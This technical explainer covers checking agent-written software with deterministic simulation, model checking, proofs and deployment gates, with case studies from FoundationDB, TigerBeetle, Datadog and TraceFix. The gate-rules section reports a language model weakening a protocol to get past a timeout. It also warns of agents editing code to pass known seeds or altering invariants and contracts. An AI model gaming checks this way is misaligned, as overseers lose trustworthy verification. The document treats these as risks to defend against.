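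If a check fails, the simulator reports the seed. Anyone who runs the same code with the same seed gets the same failure, and can add logging or stop the run just before it. After a code change, the same seed may lead to different events, because a single extra message or random number alters everything after it. A pass with the old seed is therefore weak evidence that a fix worked.

Because the simulator controls the clock, a thirty-second timeout doesn't take thirty seconds to simulate. TigerBeetle (2023), which makes a database for financial transactions, reported that 3.3 seconds of simulation covered 39 minutes of operation, a speedup of about 700 times.

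### FoundationDB and BUGGIFY

The method became widely known through FoundationDB, a distributed database that a startup began in 2009 and Apple bought in 2015. Antithesis, a company FoundationDB veterans founded in 2018, says the team built a deterministic simulation of a network before writing any of the database. The team also created Flow, an extension of C++, so the same source code could run in production and in the simulator.

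FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* describes running an entire cluster in a single-threaded process, tens of thousands of times a night. In one test, the database stores keys arranged in a ring. Transactions keep changing the ring in ways that should leave it whole, so a broken ring means transactions have interfered with one another. Meanwhile, the simulator fills disks, slows machines down, and shuts off and restarts machines.

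FoundationDB's developers competed to design the faults that exposed the toughest bugs. The winner, "swizzle-clogging", stops the network connections of a random group of machines one by one over a few seconds, then restores them one by one in a random order.

These faults all come from outside the program. Developers can also put faults inside it with BUGGIFY, a condition they write at chosen points in the code. It is always false in production, but in simulation the seed sometimes makes it true. The program then does something rare but permitted, such as returning an error from an operation that nearly always succeeds, pausing in a normally fast one, or using an unusual value for a setting. A buffer with room for a million entries might never fill up in a short simulated run, but it soon will if BUGGIFY reduces its size to three. In the leased job, a developer could use BUGGIFY to sometimes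 pause the program immediately before Commit, where a stall does the most damage.

### Code built for simulation, and hypervisors for everything else

The FoundationDB approach works only if all the program's contact with the outside world goes through interfaces that a simulator can replace. This is easy to arrange in a new project but hard to add to an old one. TigerBeetle's developers took this approach from the start. Their simulator, the VOPR, uses a random seed to set the faults and mainly tests how the servers agree on the order of requests and recover from failures.

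TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026) argues that the main benefit is being able to check inside each replica, meaning each server's copy of the database. Whenever a replica commits a request, the VOPR checks that its checksum for the request matches that of any other replica that has committed it. In production, a backup makes a similar comparison only when it receives a periodic message from the primary, the server that orders the requests. The VOPR also checks that a replica with an undamaged log can restart without help, because if all the replicas crashed together and each waited for the others, the database would stay down. A test that sees only the replies to clients could miss such faults, since a majority of replicas can keep answering correctly while another is stuck.

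Existing software can instead run unchanged on a deterministic hypervisor. A hypervisor runs virtual machines, and a deterministic one controls everything that could make two runs of a virtual machine differ, including its clock and when it switches threads. Antithesis sells access to such a system. Helwer lists several open-source attempts, including hermit, which Meta released in 2022 and soon stopped actively developing, and three projects from 2026, each by one or two people.

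A hypervisor can also save and restore a snapshot of the whole machine. Suppose a program reaches an interesting state only after reading four particular bytes. Guessing all four at once could take 256^4 attempts, or about 4.3 billion. If the tester saves the state after each correct byte and continues from there, 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts are enough. Antithesis combines this kind of guided search with faults aimed at the properties under test. CNCF (2025), the foundation that hosts etcd, describes the properties as targets for the platform to break.

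The technique has found bugs that other methods missed for years. *Jesse's Notes from the Antithesis BugBash Conference*, by an engineer at MongoDB, mentions a bug that had appeared once in tens of thousands of hours of stress testing. Antithesis found it and several other rare bugs reliably in about 24 hours. Antithesis reports that an agent took about an hour to reproduce a race condition that had been in SQLite since 2010. In July 2026, the company reported bugs in every Raft implementation it had tested, despite their years of production use. The last two accounts come from the company that sells the tool, and neither gives a success rate across all the software it has tried.

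### The leased job in a simulator

Suppose the lease lasts 30 seconds and the job normally takes two. The code follows the first version of the design, in which a worker commits if its own flag is set. One seed might produce this run:

| Simulated time | Event | Owner | Done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A acquires the lease | A | 0 |
| 1 s | The simulator pauses A for 35 seconds | A | 0 |
| 30 s | The lease expires | none | 0 |
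| 31 s | B acquires the lease | B | 0 |
| 33 s | B commits | none | 1 |
| 36 s | A resumes | none | 1 |
| 37 s | A commits | none | 2 |

The invariant done ≤ 1 fails at 37 seconds. Apart from the pause, the real code took the same five steps that the model checker found. Crashing A would not have exposed the bug, because a worker that crashes loses its flag. Real systems have similar bugs. In July 2025, testing with Antithesis revealed that pausing an etcd process could make etcd return stale data.

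In the repaired version, A's commit at 37 seconds fails because A no longer owns the lease. If the code splits Commit into two database operations, the simulator can still cause a double commit by making the lease expire and letting B take over between the two.

Simulation can also test the assumption behind the liveness proof for the repaired version. That proof relies on strong fairness, which here means that a worker that keeps getting the lease eventually commits. Suppose the job takes 40 seconds. A acquires the lease at 0 seconds and loses it to B at 30. A finishes at 40, but B now owns the lease, so A's commit fails. B loses the lease back to A at 60, so B's commit fails at 70. After a simulated hour, the queue has granted 120 leases and the job still isn't done, so the fairness assumption is false for this system.

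The first version does even worse with these timings. A commits at 40 seconds and B at 70, so the customer pays twice even when no fault is injected.

### What a number of clean runs can prove

Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

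The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of n runs without a failure would be less than 5%. The bound is 0.6% for 500 seeds and 3 in 10 million for ten million seeds.

A few hundred runs reveal little about rare bugs. A two-thread counter that Hillel Wayne described for Antithesis ran 100,000 times without failing, then failed eight times in another six million runs, or about once in 750,000.

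| Runs | 95% upper bound if all pass | Chance of at least one failure at 1 in 750,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6 in 1,000 | 0.07% |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 12% |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | Over 99.99% |

The failure rate is uncertain because it is based on only eight failures. Its 95% range is roughly 0.6 to 2.6 failures per million runs, which gives a 6% to 23% chance of catching the bug in 100,000 runs. Wayne's first 100,000 runs were therefore likely to be clean. They supported only an upper bound of 3 failures in 100,000 runs, more than twenty times the rate found in the longer test. Wayne would have needed about 2.2 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

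TLC finds this race reliably because it tries every order of the steps. If a simulator chooses at random which thread takes each step, then after one thread's check there is an even chance that the other thread checks next, before the counter has changed. The bug would then appear in half of all simulated runs, compared with one in 750,000 ordinary runs. The failure rate therefore depends on the test conditions as well as the program.

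The 3/n rule also requires independent runs of unchanged code. Rerunning the same 500 seeds every night adds no evidence about the same program. If an agent sees which seeds fail and edits the code until they pass, it may have fixed only those cases, so a gate should test the final version on new seeds. Guided search usually finds more bugs than independent runs would, but 3/n isn't a valid bound when it finds none, because each run builds on earlier ones.

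### Cases that the simulator never generates

A bound of 3 in 10 million applies only to the faults and requests that the simulator generates, with the probabilities its developers chose. Suppose the simulator for the leased job crashes workers but never pauses them or delays their messages for long, and every job takes two seconds. The first version of the code never fails under these conditions, so it would pass all ten million runs. The bound would be correct for the simulated conditions, but it wouldn't apply to a company whose workers sometimes stall for 35 seconds.

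TigerBeetle had a bug that its simulator missed for a similar reason. To answer a query with two conditions, such as "account 29042 and category 184", the database goes through an index for each and keeps the records that appear in both. When one index was ahead, the other had to skip forward, and the skipping code sometimes stopped too early and left out matching records. Four of TigerBeetle's fuzzers performed queries, and two of them, including the VOPR, combined several conditions. But as TigerBeetle's *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* (2025) explains, their test data always kept the matching records next to one another in every index. Neither index ever had to skip, so running more seeds would not have exposed the bug.

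Jepsen, a group that tests distributed databases from the outside, found the bug with less orderly data. TigerBeetle's developers then rewrote the fuzzer to generate random records and queries and compare the results with a detailed model of the database. The rewritten fuzzer easily reproduced the bug. Jepsen's *TigerBeetle 0.16.11* (2025) reports seven crashes and two safety problems: this bug and incorrect timestamps in a debugging interface.

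Some software has so many ordinary bugs that rare faults hardly matter. *ParticleDB 1.1.4* (Kingsbury, 2026) reports 96 issues in a new database that, according to Jepsen, was built for AI and with AI. Most of the issues appeared with one server, one client and no faults. TigerBeetle and ParticleDB differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how much simulation helped. Still, simple tests should come before simulation, since they would have exposed most of ParticleDB's problems with much less effort.

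### Bugs planted on purpose in rqlite

A simulation can also pass because its checks are too weak to detect a failure. *Mutation testing* measures this by planting bugs in the code and seeing whether the tests catch them. For the leased job, an engineer could remove the repaired version's check that the worker owns the lease. If the simulation still passes, either it never creates a situation where the missing check matters, or it doesn't count the commits properly.

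Antithesis' *Why we taught agents to break distributed safety properties* (2026) describes an agent that wrote tests for rqlite, an open-source database that uses Raft to keep copies of a SQLite database on several machines. The agent first used the source code and documentation to infer properties that rqlite should have. It then wrote test programs that, for example, store rows with unique keys, record which writes the cluster acknowledges, and later read the rows back. Antithesis ran these programs against a cluster of three voting machines and one read-only copy while injecting crashes and network faults.

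The tests found three new bugs, two affecting safety or correctness and one affecting liveness. Philip O'Toole, rqlite's creator, promptly fixed them. A scan of the whole codebase with Claude Fable had apparently missed all three.

The agent then planted bugs that should violate the properties, one property at a time, and the tests caught a planted bug for 11 of the 13. The agent made between two and five attempts for each of the 11. The purpose was to improve the tests until they could fail, so the result doesn't measure how good the tests were as first written. It also doesn't measure what share of real bugs they would catch, because tests that catch one bug per property could miss a subtler one.

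The two misses concern promises that matter to users:

- A linearizable read must return the latest committed data. The agent tried four times without the tests catching a planted bug. To notice a violation, a test has to read at a moment when some machine is out of date, and it has to know which write the answer should have included.
- A write that the database has acknowledged must survive even if every machine in the cluster dies at once. The agent tried only once. Here the test has to kill all the machines together, soon enough after the write that a faulty version would lose it.

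Antithesis sorts unsuccessful attempts into three groups: the buggy code never ran, it ran but no check detected the bug, or the attempt gave no usable result. The first needs a test that reaches the code, and the second needs a stronger check. Neither miss means that rqlite violates the property being tested. But nobody has shown that these tests can fail when it does, so passing them is little evidence that the two properties hold.

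Antithesis sells the platform and chose the example, and rqlite was a favorable case. In *Antithesis chooses rqlite to demonstrate AI-assisted testing*, O'Toole reports that an Antithesis engineer said the agent worked out rqlite's invariants easily because the project had clean code and a strong test suite. A hastily written program with few tests and little documentation would give an agent less information about its invariants.

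### Disks, processors and deadlines

Deterministic simulation runs real code against a simulated disk and network, which fail only in the ways their developers anticipated. Several bugs reached FoundationDB because the operating system behaved in subtler ways than its developers had believed, and they had built the same mistake into the simulator. They therefore also test hardware failures on physical machines. Similarly, TigerBeetle's *A Descent Into the Vörtex* (2025) describes a second test system that its developers added. This system injects faults into a cluster of ordinary release binaries and uses the real client libraries, but it cannot repeat a run exactly.

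Simulators also miss some effects of multicore processors. Suppose x and y both start at 0. One thread sets x to 1 and then reads y, while another sets y to 1 and then reads x. If the threads take turns on one core, at least one must read a 1, whatever the order. On two cores, both can read 0, because each core may briefly hold its own write in a buffer where the other can't see it. A lock that uses x and y as flags could then admit both threads at once.

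Helwer points out that hypervisors such as Antithesis' run everything on a single core, so they cannot test for multicore effects. They can still find the race in Wayne's counter, which needs only a badly timed switch between threads. Software that emulates the processor could in principle reproduce multicore effects, but the one deterministic emulator Helwer describes runs about 100 times slower than real hardware, and the program it is based on doesn't reproduce these effects properly. FoundationDB and TigerBeetle partly avoid the problem by running their core logic on one thread.

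Another reason liveness is difficult to test is that random faults tend to end before they cause lasting trouble. TigerBeetle's *Simulation Testing For Liveness* (2023) gives the example of three replicas, A, B and C, where A can send messages but not receive any. A receives nothing from the primary, so it requests a new one. B and C accept the request, but A doesn't receive the result and sends another request, so the database never resumes processing transactions. In a simulation with random faults, A's connection would soon recover and the run would pass.

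TigerBeetle's developers therefore added a second phase. After a period of random faults, the VOPR picks a majority of the replicas, restarts any that are down and repairs the connections between them. It makes all the other faults permanent. The chosen replicas must then process every transaction without help from the rest.

This exposed a new bug in how replicas recover missing log entries. Replica A needed entries 5 and 6 and alternated its requests between B and C. It kept requesting entry 5 from B, which only C had, and entry 6 from C, which only B had. Under random faults, A would eventually have restarted, resetting the pattern and hiding the bug.

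The VOPR reports such a bug when the replicas haven't caught up within a time limit. The limit replaces the liveness property with the safety property that the work finishes by a deadline. If the limit is too short, a slow recovery looks like a permanent failure. A model checker avoids this by finding a loop that the system can repeat forever, but a simulation almost never returns to exactly the same state, because its clock and random number generator keep changing. When the 40-second job is still unfinished after an hour, the simulator can report only that time ran out, and an engineer or agent has to work out from the log that the job will never finish.

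## How are these checks combined before deployment?

Simulation and model checking leave different gaps, so teams that deploy agent-written code tend to combine several checks. The most detailed accounts come from Datadog, whose engineers describe two servers that agents wrote, an optimizer that replaces running code without human approval, and a platform that runs specifications directly.

This evidence comes from Datadog itself, apart from one article by Anthropic, which makes the Claude Code tool that Datadog uses. Nobody built the same systems with ordinary tests and code review for comparison, so the accounts show that the checks caught certain bugs, but not how much more reliable they made the software.

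### redis-rust: one check at a time

redis-rust imitates Redis, a widely used data store that keeps its contents in memory. Keles and colleagues built it with a single agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.5. After a few hours of discussion about the architecture, the agent had a working server that compiled and passed its tests. Many details were subtly wrong, however. Some error messages, for example, differed from Redis's in ways that looked reasonable. The engineers had no tools for detecting such faults, so they added checks one by one as they found gaps in the existing ones.

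| Gap | Check that the engineers added |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tests missed wrong behavior | A simple table in memory that processed the same operations, so that its answers could be compared with the server's |
| The table could not expose faults that depend on timing | Deterministic simulation with injected faults |
| The simulation needed invariants to check | TLA+ specifications of how servers copy data and exchange news about one another |
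| Merging data from several servers needed a mathematical guarantee | Bounded proofs in Kani |
| The whole system still needed testing | Maelstrom, a test framework for distributed systems, with one, three and five servers |
| Tests did not show how the server handled real workloads | A second cluster that received the same traffic as a Redis cluster |

In redis-rust, servers can change their copies of some data separately and combine them later. The result must not depend on the order in which the copies are combined. The engineers wanted a proof as well as a simulation because a simulation tries only some pairs of copies, whereas Kani can check every pair up to a given size.

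The last check showed that redis-rust used eight times as much memory as Redis, partly because it reserved 512 buffers at startup, a setting that suited a benchmark. None of the proofs could have exposed this problem, because nobody had specified a memory limit. The agent reduced memory use by 87% within minutes, which would bring it close to Redis's level.

### Helix: from 500 seeds to 10 million

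Helix, like the widely used system Kafka, passes streams of messages between programs. This time the engineers wrote down the main invariants before the agents wrote any code. The engineers, not the agents, decided, for example, whether a message must be safe on disk before Helix acknowledges it. The engineers turned their design records into TLA+ specifications and reused the same invariants in the other checks.

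| Check | Time | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the TLA+ specification | 2 minutes | The design, as a reader understands it |
| Deterministic simulation | About 5 seconds | The real code, in random runs with faults |
| Stateright | 30–60 seconds | Every reachable state of a model |
| Kani | About 60 seconds | The code, for all inputs up to a bound |
| Measurements and benchmarks | Seconds to minutes | The running system |

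Sharing invariants keeps the checks consistent, but an invariant nobody thought of will be missing from all of them. The engineers added some tests that don't depend on these invariants, such as checking that compressing and then decompressing data restores the original.

Simulation did most of the work. One bug it caught was in the write-ahead log, where a server records changes so that it can recover them after a crash. The faulty code worked as follows:

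1. The server held part of the log in memory, ready to write to disk.
2. It removed that part from memory before the disk had confirmed the write.
3. The simulator made the disk fail at that moment.
4. The server never retried the write, so the data was lost.

The fix was to work on a copy and leave the original in place. Keles and colleagues say that a reviewer could easily miss such a bug, and that unit tests don't find it because it appears only when a fault happens at a particular moment.

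The first target was 500 passing seeds for each component. Once every component passed, the engineers ran 10 million seeds across all of them. At five seconds per seed, 500 seeds take about 42 minutes on one processor and 10 million take about 580 days. The runs are independent, so a thousand processors could finish the larger set in about 14 hours. The larger set was also better evidence because the agents had repaired the code until it passed the first 500 seeds.

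Tests of the whole system then checked that consumers could read every acknowledged message, that each consumer's position in the stream only moved forward, and that a change of leader never lost a write. A server that never acknowledged anything would pass all three checks. Benchmarks and real traffic would expose such a server immediately, but they might not expose a stall that happens only after an unusual sequence of faults.

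People defined the system and its invariants, reviewed and strengthened the simulation, set performance targets, and approved changes to the architecture. The agents did nearly everything else, including drafting the designs. Helix later carried about 10,000 messages per second in Datadog's staging environment, where engineers test software before production. According to Anthropic's *How Datadog built a “universal machine tool” for Claude Code* (2026), the first working version took a few days, but preparing it for production took much longer and involved more people. The rollout was still under way in July 2026.

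### Unicron: replacing code without human approval

Unicron computes running totals and averages from the measurements that Datadog's customers send. Chen and Nalla, in *Closing the verification loop, Part 2*, describe how a language model rewrites the function that does this for a particular customer, and how a server starts using the new version with no human review. The process has five stages:

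1. Specialization: software writes the customer's identity and query settings into the function as constants.
2. Evolution: the language model produces faster variants over several generations, building on the best earlier ones.
3. Formal verification: Verus checks the libraries that the function calls to decode incoming messages.
4. Shadow evaluation: the server runs the new function on real messages that the optimizer has never had access to, and compares the output with that of the existing function.
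5. Live replacement: the server finishes its current batch with the old code and uses the new code for the next one.

The proofs in the third stage cover only the decoding libraries, so they don't show that the new function computes the right totals. They show that decoding numbers causes no overflow, loops are bounded, memory accesses are valid, and the libraries correctly parse one compressed number format.

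The evidence that the totals are correct is the comparison in the fourth stage. The server computes a hash of each function's output, a short code that depends on the whole output, and rejects the new function if the two hashes differ. Holding back the messages prevents the optimizer from producing a function that simply returns the expected output. But the comparison still tests only finitely many inputs, so a function that mishandled negative numbers would pass if the held-back messages contained none. A function that reproduced a bug in the old one would also pass.

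The new code runs in a sandbox, which blocks access to the server's memory and operating system unless Datadog allows it. This limits the damage that faulty code can do to the rest of the server, but the code can still return a wrong total.

In one test, a customer had 100 queries, each about a different service. The old function compared every measurement with all 100 filters. The language model replaced these comparisons with a table built once at the start, so each measurement needed only one lookup. Together with specialization, this raised throughput by 270%, from 7,106 to 26,263 messages per second. A second workload improved by 541%.

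Chen and Nalla attribute Unicron's autonomy to its narrow task, in which a machine can check every property they care about. For the totals, though, the check compares outputs on sample traffic. This requires a trusted version of the function, which already exists for Unicron's task but not for a new application.

### Temper: running the specification itself

In Temper, which Sesh Nalla of Datadog develops with Rita Agafonova, the agent writes no application code for the main logic. It writes a specification, and a fixed program called the kernel checks and runs it. The specification has three parts:

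- Behavior: the possible states, the actions that move between them, the conditions for each action (its guards), and the invariants.
- Data: the types of record, their fields, and the actions that each type supports.
- Permissions: who can perform which action on which record. Temper denies anything that the rules don't allow, and a person can then approve the request once or for a wider range of cases.

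The smallest example in Temper's repository is a label that is either active or archived. The only action is to archive it, and the invariant is that an archived label never changes again. If a program tries to archive the label twice, the server returns an error because the server's table of actions contains no step out of the archived state. Developers therefore don't have to write a separate check that could conflict with the specification.

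Before the kernel loads a specification, it runs four layers of checks:

1. Z3 checks that each guard can be satisfied and that each invariant is inductive.
2. Stateright visits every reachable state and checks the invariants in each one.
3. A deterministic simulation runs the table of actions that the real server uses, while losing, delaying and reordering messages and causing crashes.
4. A testing library tries 1,000 random sequences of up to thirty actions. If one violates an invariant, the library looks for a shorter sequence that does the same.

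For a small specification, all four take less than a second in total.

In the leased job, one layer can catch an error that another misses. If an agent wrote a guard that allowed a commit only when done is both 0 and 1, nobody could ever commit. Stateright would pass the design because it would find no double commit, but Z3 would report that no values satisfy the guard.

Stateright can show whether a failure in the first layer comes from a bug or from a weak invariant, such as done ≤ 1 in the repaired lease. If the complete search finds no violation, the agent should strengthen the invariant rather than change the design.

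The third layer can find faults that aren't in the specification. Suppose the server performs a commit but its reply gets lost, so the worker sends the request again. The simulation could expose an error in how the server handles the repeated request, whereas a search of the specification assumes that each action happens exactly as written. Temper's developers report that simulation caught errors in how their software evaluated guards, which integration tests would have missed.

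The random sequences add less, because if Stateright has already searched every state, they cannot reveal another violation in the same table of actions. They mainly protect against a mistake in the search itself, and they cannot find a violation that takes more than thirty actions.

### How Temper treats liveness

In March 2026, Temper's repository listed safety and liveness among the properties that the Stateright layer checks, and a paper in the repository described the search the same way. By May, the repository's main description covered only safety invariants.

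Stateright's built-in liveness check ignores cycles, so Temper's second layer would pass the repaired lease unless Temper adds its own cycle detection. The simulation and the random tests cannot make up for this because they try only finite runs.

Checking safety alone can also miss a specification in which the job can never be done. Suppose a worker can commit only after a flag called "approved" is set, but no action in the specification sets it. The guard is satisfiable, because the flag could in principle be true, and every safety check passes, because the job is never committed twice. Stateright's "sometimes" property would catch this mistake, because it requires the search to find at least one reachable state that meets a condition, such as done = 1. This doesn't show that every run reaches such a state, but it takes little extra work and would expose designs in which success is impossible.

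### Control logic and everything else

Temper suits control logic, the part of a program that decides which action can happen next. For example, control logic governs how an order moves from submitted to paid to shipped, or a support ticket from open to resolved. Such logic usually has few enough states to search completely. According to Anthropic, ordinary applications spread these rules across request handlers, database constraints and background jobs, so there is no single description to check.

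The restrictions that make checking easy also limit what Temper can express. As of March 2026, its state could not contain decimal numbers, such as prices, and a guard could not refer to elapsed time, such as "idle for 30 days". An action could not have different effects in different cases, so a discount for large orders required two actions. Code that decodes images or sorts records doesn't fit this form. Datadog advises having agents supply proofs along with such code.

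Temper runs connections to outside systems as separate sandboxed modules. In March, its developers listed formal verification of these modules as planned work. For the leased job, Temper could prove that the queue records only one commit, but the proof would not cover the request to charge the customer's card, which would go through such a module. The developers also planned proofs that span several types of record, which a rule such as "ship an order only after its payment succeeds" would need.

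Katagami, a library of design styles and one of Temper's first production applications, shows both the value and the limits of this approach. A guard in its specification prevents an agent from submitting a style for review until all five required sections and a rendered example exist, but it doesn't check whether the sections are any good. Later, a batch of jobs timed out because too many requests were competing for a shared part of Temper's software. The specification had passed its checks, but those checks don't limit how long Temper's kernel takes under heavy load.

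### TraceFix: protocols for groups of agents

The same methods can check how agents work together. For example, two agents might each hold a resource the other needs and wait forever. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the model checker TLC to find such problems before the agents start working.

A language model first lists the agents, the resources they share, and the messages they can send one another. It then writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, a notation that translates into TLA+. The model checker TLC verifies that the agents cannot deadlock, that two agents never hold the same lock, and that no locks or unread messages remain at the end. If TLC finds a violation, the language model uses the counterexample to repair the steps, but it cannot change the list of agents, resources and messages.

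In one example, a developer agent locked the code repository and then requested the build server, while a testing agent locked the build server and then requested the repository. The repair removed the deadlock by having each agent use only one of the two locks. This is correct only if neither agent needed both resources at once, which TLC was not set up to check.

Xia and colleagues tested TraceFix on 48 tasks with three to seven agents each. TLC accepted 30 protocols at the first attempt and the other 18 after one to four repairs. The largest protocol had 7.7 million states, and every final check took less than a minute. TraceFix limits how many messages can wait in each queue, but it reports a violation if a protocol exceeds the limit, so the search doesn't silently skip such runs.

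Xia and colleagues measured the effect of the repairs by running agents with verified and unverified protocols in otherwise identical conditions. With unverified protocols, 31.1% of runs got stuck, compared with 14.1% with verified ones. Unlike Datadog's accounts, this experiment has a comparison group, so it supports the claim that checking the protocol helped.

The agents still got stuck in 14.1% of runs because they received the verified steps in a prompt, and language models don't always follow prompts exactly. A monitor blocks messages and locks that aren't in the protocol, but it doesn't enforce the order of steps. In the main comparison of setups, Xia and colleagues attributed the remaining deadlocks to agents taking steps out of order. Temper avoids this problem because its kernel rejects any action that the current state doesn't allow.

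TraceFix doesn't check liveness. Xia and colleagues explain that agents often have legitimate reasons to repeat a loop, such as revising a document until a reviewer approves it. A check that ruled out every endless loop would reject these protocols, so a liveness check would need fairness assumptions, such as how often the reviewer approves.

### Letting agents choose the verifier

Setting up a verification tool can be difficult even for programmers. In *FM Meets AI*, Beyer, Lemberger and Wachowitz wrote "skills" for finding and running more than 60 verifiers. Skills are instruction files that an agent loads when it needs them. The agent matches a program to a category in an annual verifier competition, picks the tool with the best results in that category, and runs it in an isolated environment.

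Beyer and colleagues asked Claude Code to check a C program that used linked lists for memory errors. Without the skills, it found no verifier on the computer and used tests built into the compiler. With the skills, it chose and ran PredatorHP, a formal verifier that had ranked first for linked lists. Claude Code correctly concluded both times that the program was safe.

In another example, a user asked for a Java program with a precondition and postcondition, and for a tool to verify them. Without the skills, the agent first wrote a separate Dafny program to verify the algorithm, and the user had to explain that the Java code itself needed checking. With the skills, the agent prepared the Java code for verification from the start and ran a suitable tool. These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often agents choose the right tool or property.

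The skills are useful during development, but a deployment gate should use tools the team chose in advance. If an agent could try verifiers until one accepted its program, one faulty tool among the sixty would be enough to let a wrong program through.

### Rules for a gate

Datadog's engineers first run the fastest check that could expose a fault. In Helix, simulation takes about 5 seconds, Stateright 45 and Kani 60. If each check rejects 20% of the versions that reach it, running them in that order takes an average of 5 + 0.8 × 45 + 0.64 × 60 ≈ 79 seconds per version, while the reverse order takes about 99 seconds. If rejections are independent, sorting the checks by time divided by probability of rejection, lowest first, gives the shortest average time, so a slow check should come first if it catches far more mistakes.

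The order of the checks changes only how quickly the gate rejects bad versions, because a version must pass every check before deployment. Design checks are an exception to ordering by running time alone, because they can run before any code exists. If the lease design allows a double commit, finding this first saves the agent from writing and simulating code it will have to replace.

A timeout must never count as a pass, but the gate should report it separately from a violation so that the agent doesn't start repairing correct code. Xia and colleagues found that when TLC ran out of time, the language model sometimes removed branches from a protocol to make the search smaller, and the result matched the original task less closely. An agent can safely add a proof hint or split a proof into smaller steps, but a person should approve any change that removes behavior from the model, lowers a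 bound or weakens a property.

The agent that writes the code should not be able to change the gate's requirements. These include the invariants, postconditions, fairness assumptions, model size, faults injected in simulation, and time limits. Unicron's proofs are in the same files as the code they describe, which keeps the two consistent. But an agent with permission to edit the file could change both, so the gate should compare the contracts with an approved copy. Temper's developers require human approval when the system proposes changes to its own specifications, and the new version must then pass all four layers again.

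Every edit needs a new check, including edits that aren't supposed to change behavior. While making redis-rust faster, the agent broke a test of whether reads return the latest data on a single server. Datadog's rule was to run the full simulation suite after each optimization and undo the change if anything failed. With proofs, a team can save time by rechecking only the affected parts. A function's callers rely only on its contract, so their proofs need rechecking only if the contract changes.

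The gate should also record exactly which version passed, for example by storing a hash of the compiled program, and deployment should accept only that version. Otherwise an agent could edit the code after the checks finish. Changing the compiler, solver or configuration also requires rerunning the checks, even if the code is unchanged.

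## Does the specification say what was wanted?

A gate that compares code with an approved specification stops agents from changing the specification later. But the specification may have been wrong when someone approved it, and a verifier can't detect that.

### The maximum of a list

Suppose someone asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list. This Dafny method always returns 0, and Dafny accepts it:

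```
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The method has no "ensures" line, so Dafny checks only basic properties, such as termination. Adding "ensures result >= 0" doesn't help, because 0 satisfies it. It would also make Dafny reject a correct program, because the largest number in [−5, −2] is −2.

A contract that matches the request needs three lines:

```
  requires |nums| > 0
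  ensures result in nums
  ensures forall x :: x in nums ==> x <= result
```

The list must not be empty, the result must come from the list, and no number in the list may be larger. Contracts that come close to this one can still admit wrong programs:

| Contract | A wrong program that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The result is in the list | Returns the first number |
| No number in the list is larger than the result | Returns the maximum plus one |
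| Both postconditions, for lists of exactly one number | Returns the first number |
| Both postconditions, for lists of negative length | Any program |

The proof in the last row is vacuous, meaning that the statement holds whatever the code does. No list has a negative length, so the program cannot violate the statement on any input.

Language models write contracts with similar faults. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A verifier accepted a language model's contract for this method. The postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter become some uppercase letter, so "b" could become "Q", and it allows any result for other characters. The precondition excludes characters such as "+", which the method handles correctly. Repairing the contract requires a stronger postcondition and a weaker precondition.

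### 99.1% accepted, 5.3% with a postcondition

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how much an acceptance rate can leave out. They reproduced a 2025 pipeline that has a language model write a program in Dafny, then verifies the program and translates it into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of programming problems, with ten attempts per problem, and examined the results at three levels: whether Dafny accepts the program, whether the program has any postcondition, and whether at least one postcondition refers to a predicate or function defined in the specification, such as a predicate "MaxCorrect" that states what a maximum is.

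| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny accepts the program | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | About 11% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition that refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The pipeline's prompt never asked for postconditions. Its example contains a method without one, followed by a list of expected results. Dafny assumes these results hold during the proof and checks them only when the program runs. The figures therefore show that acceptance meant little in this pipeline, but they don't measure how well Opus 4.7 writes contracts when asked to.

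Vempaty and colleagues also warn that a missing reference doesn't make a proof vacuous. A function that doubles x could have the postcondition "r == 2 * x", which is complete but fails at the third level. A predicate that is always true would pass that level. The second level is easier to interpret, because without a postcondition Dafny cannot have proved that a program returns the right result.

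Most of the programs were correct anyway, and 92.6% of the HumanEval attempts passed ordinary tests. But the evidence that they were correct comes from the tests, because the proofs rarely covered the programs' results.

Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own pipeline, which rejects any component that lacks a reference to the specification. Of the fully verified Rust programs it produced, 11.48% of 1,080 on one benchmark and 14.82% of 1,545 on another failed hidden tests. These rates only roughly measure how often specifications are weak. Some failures may come from the translation into Rust or from limits on computing resources, and the tests miss a weak specification if the code happens to be right. Of the 1,316 programs that passed the tests on the second benchmark, only 535 also passed checks of their specifications.

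### How faithfully language models translate a request

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested specification writing separately from coding. Agents read 581 programming-contest problems and wrote Verus conditions for valid inputs and correct outputs. A specification passed if it accepted every valid case and rejected every invalid one. Many cases came from contestants who had looked for inputs that would break one another's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%.

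In one of their examples, the task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list. In [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], counting from 0, the first 20 is at position 1. A specification that only requires the position to contain a 20 also accepts position 3. Another specification requires each number to be strictly larger than the one before, which excludes this list.

The language models usually understood the problems. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could solve 153 of the 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification when it was working in Python. It was also unreliable at checking its own specifications, and approved 49 of 191 wrong ones (25.7%).

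Studies of mathematics show that a translation can also remove the mistake that a check was supposed to find. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 steps from correct mathematical solutions and changed each one slightly to make it false. A faithful translation of a false step should not be provable, so they asked eight systems to translate the false steps into Lean and then tested whether an automatic prover could prove the translations.

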